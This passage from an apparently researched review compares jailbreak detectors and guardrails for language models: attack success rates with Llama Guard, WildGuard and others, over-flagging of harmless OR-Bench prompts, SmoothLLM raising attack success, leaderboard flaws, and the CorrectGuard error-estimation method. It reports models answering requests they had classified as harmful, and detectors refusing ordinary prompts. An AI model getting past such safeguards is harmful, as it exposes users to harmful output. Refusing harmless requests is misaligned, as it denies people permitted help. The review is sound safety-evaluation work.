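| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% | 59.6% | 34.3% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 18.5% |
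| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

Better detection reduced successful attacks on both Vicuna and Llama 3, but it helped Vicuna much more. Llama Guard stopped about 30% of the attacks on Llama 3 but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, because most of the attacks it stopped would have failed anyway. Replacing Prompt Guard with WildGuard stopped another 24 of every 100 attacks, which prevented about 16 successes with Vicuna and only two with Llama 3.

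A buyer therefore can't tell from a detector's score alone how much safety it adds. A detection is useful only if the model would have answered the attack, and ordinary detector benchmarks don't separate these detections from the rest. Two detectors with the same detection rate could differ greatly in how many such attacks they catch.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily make a detector redundant. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models both to classify prompts and to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour contradicted its classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. In many of these cases, the model answered a request it had classified as harmful, which a simple check of the input could have stopped. The percentages appear to include harmless prompts that the model refused, so the share of prompts where a check could have prevented harm is smaller.

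Wang and colleagues also measured the burden on ordinary users, using 805 everyday instructions and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. One version of SelfDefend, a guardrail that runs a second copy of a language model as a check, flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when it checked only the prompt and fewer than 5% when it also checked the answer. With Llama 3, checking the answer too raised the attack success rate only from 14.3% to 15.8%. Many developers would probably accept that tradeoff, although checking answers takes longer.

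Adding a safeguard can also make a model more vulnerable to attack. SmoothLLM, which alters several copies of the prompt and compares the answers, raised the average success rate of attacks against Llama 3 from 23.7% to 30.3%.

The review's leaderboard shows how a poorly chosen contest could reward the wrong product. It averages five measures, including delay and memory use. Prompt Guard comes first, although it let through about 60% of attacks. The version of GuardReasoner with the lowest attack success comes last of 13 because it is slow and needs a lot of memory. Developers trying to top this leaderboard would gain more by shrinking their models than by stopping more attacks.

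These are laboratory results for two fairly small, older models, and the average gives each kind of attack equal weight, regardless of how often people use it. Attackers who adapt to a detector succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest. The results also measure harmful texts rather than injuries or crimes, and some people who get such a text would have found the information elsewhere or never used it.

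*RealHarm* (2025) gets closer to actual harm by collecting documented failures of deployed language models and replaying the conversations, turn by turn, through ten moderation systems to estimate how many incidents they would have prevented. But a replay can't show whether a blocked user would have tried again, and documented failures may not be typical. For agents, Zheng and colleagues run detectors inside simulated workplaces and measure how often attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

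### Errors in traffic that nobody may read

Operators could in principle measure the third link themselves by checking a sample of real verdicts, but privacy rules often forbid anyone to read the messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) propose using a second model to predict, from each message and the detector's verdict, whether the verdict is right. They build this model with labelled public data, so no person has to see the live traffic.

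They tested it on 13 public datasets, holding out each in turn to simulate unfamiliar traffic. The three detectors did poorly. Averaged over the datasets, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B was right 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard 8B 68% and GPT-OSS Safeguard 69%, and each missed roughly half of the unsafe items. Four of the datasets contain prompt injections hidden in other material, which may explain part of the poor results. The best second model for each detector was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. It correctly predicted whether the detector's verdict was right 84% of the time for Granite Guardian, 79% for Qwen3Guard and 83% for GPT-OSS Safeguard.

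Predicting whether a detector's verdict is wrong is close to giving a second opinion. When there are only two possible verdicts, predicting that "safe" is wrong is the same as answering "unsafe". The 26-point gain for Granite Guardian is the difference in accuracy between a small detector and GPT-5.4. An operator who is allowed to show the traffic to GPT-5.4 could use it directly as a detector, if the cost is acceptable.

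Cheaper second models give a probability, which an operator can use to sort verdicts from most to least doubtful. With the best of these models, an operator could accept 37.5% to 52.0% of verdicts, depending on the detector, and send the rest to a stronger check. Of the accepted verdicts, 15% would be wrong, compared with 33% to 44% if the operator accepted every verdict. But the researchers set the cutoff for a 15% error rate using the correct labels, which an operator wouldn't have.

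The probabilities are also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, where even the best differ from the true accuracy by about 20 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method can rank verdicts but can't estimate how accurate a detector is overall. They also tried a version for operators who may not let even a machine read the messages, which uses a scrambled fingerprint of each text. At an error rate of 10%, this version could accept 14.4% of verdicts for one detector and under 2% for the other two. Operators still have no good way to tell whether a new detector has made a product safer when nobody may read the traffic.

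### The case for and against open competition

Open competition clearly helps buyers compare guardrails. Before July 2025, a buyer would have had little public evidence that LLM Guard let almost every plain harmful request through, and a vendor has no incentive to publish such a result about its own product. When organisers run a neutral test once, buyers don't each have to repeat the work.

A shared test also helps small teams compete. BELLS-O covers 17 developers, and many detectors are small enough for a research group to train. In Wang and colleagues' test, the strongest guardrails were GuardReasoner and WildGuard, both from research teams, while Meta's Llama Guard barely helped Llama 3. Without a shared test, most buyers would probably have chosen the better-known Llama Guard. Having many entrants is also useful because detectors can be combined. In a shared spam test, the 53 filters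 entered worked much better together than the best one did alone.

The third benefit, pressure on weak products, is harder to demonstrate. Evidence for it would be products that improved or disappeared after a poor result. Lakera Guard did have a higher detection rate in BELLS-O, but no evidence links the change to the benchmark.

One objection is that developers tune their models to the benchmarks. In Ming and colleagues' results, the Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard models are within about five points of one another on the public benchmarks but about 15 points apart on the new threats. This pattern would be expected if all the developers had worked on the same familiar benchmarks, but it could also mean that those benchmarks have become too easy to separate good detectors. In either case, gaining another point on them matters little to a user.

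Marketing makes this worse, because a vendor can advertise a high ranking regardless of what the test measured, as IBM did with GuardBench. A customer who believes that a top-ranked detector stops jailbreaks may remove other safeguards, which could make the product less safe than before.

Competition also directs effort towards the harms that benchmarks measure. As Waibl and colleagues acknowledge, BELLS-O has no long conversations, agents or real traffic, so improving a detector in those areas does not raise its ranking. The one threat that Sangfor's system could not close involved a language with little training data, and few leaderboards would lower a vendor's score for ignoring it. Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by adding categories, but they will always be behind what users are doing.

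A large part of the field isn't publicly compared with rivals. Anthropic, for example, runs its own classifiers around its models and doesn't offer them as separate products, so neither BELLS team could test them. Better scores among the products on sale therefore aren't evidence that the detectors protecting some of the most widely used chatbots have improved.

The case for competition assumes that buyers act on neutral scores, but none of the studies cited here tracks what a company bought or whether it switched detectors after a benchmark came out. Waibl and colleagues wrote in 2026 that practitioners had no reliable basis for comparison, which suggests that earlier benchmarks had not yet given buyers what they needed. Sangfor's detector is the best example of customers influencing a product, and the pressure came from complaints about messages that had got through, not from a ranking.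 A bank can see that its chatbot has helped someone gamble, but it can't easily tell whether a rival's detector would have caught the request.
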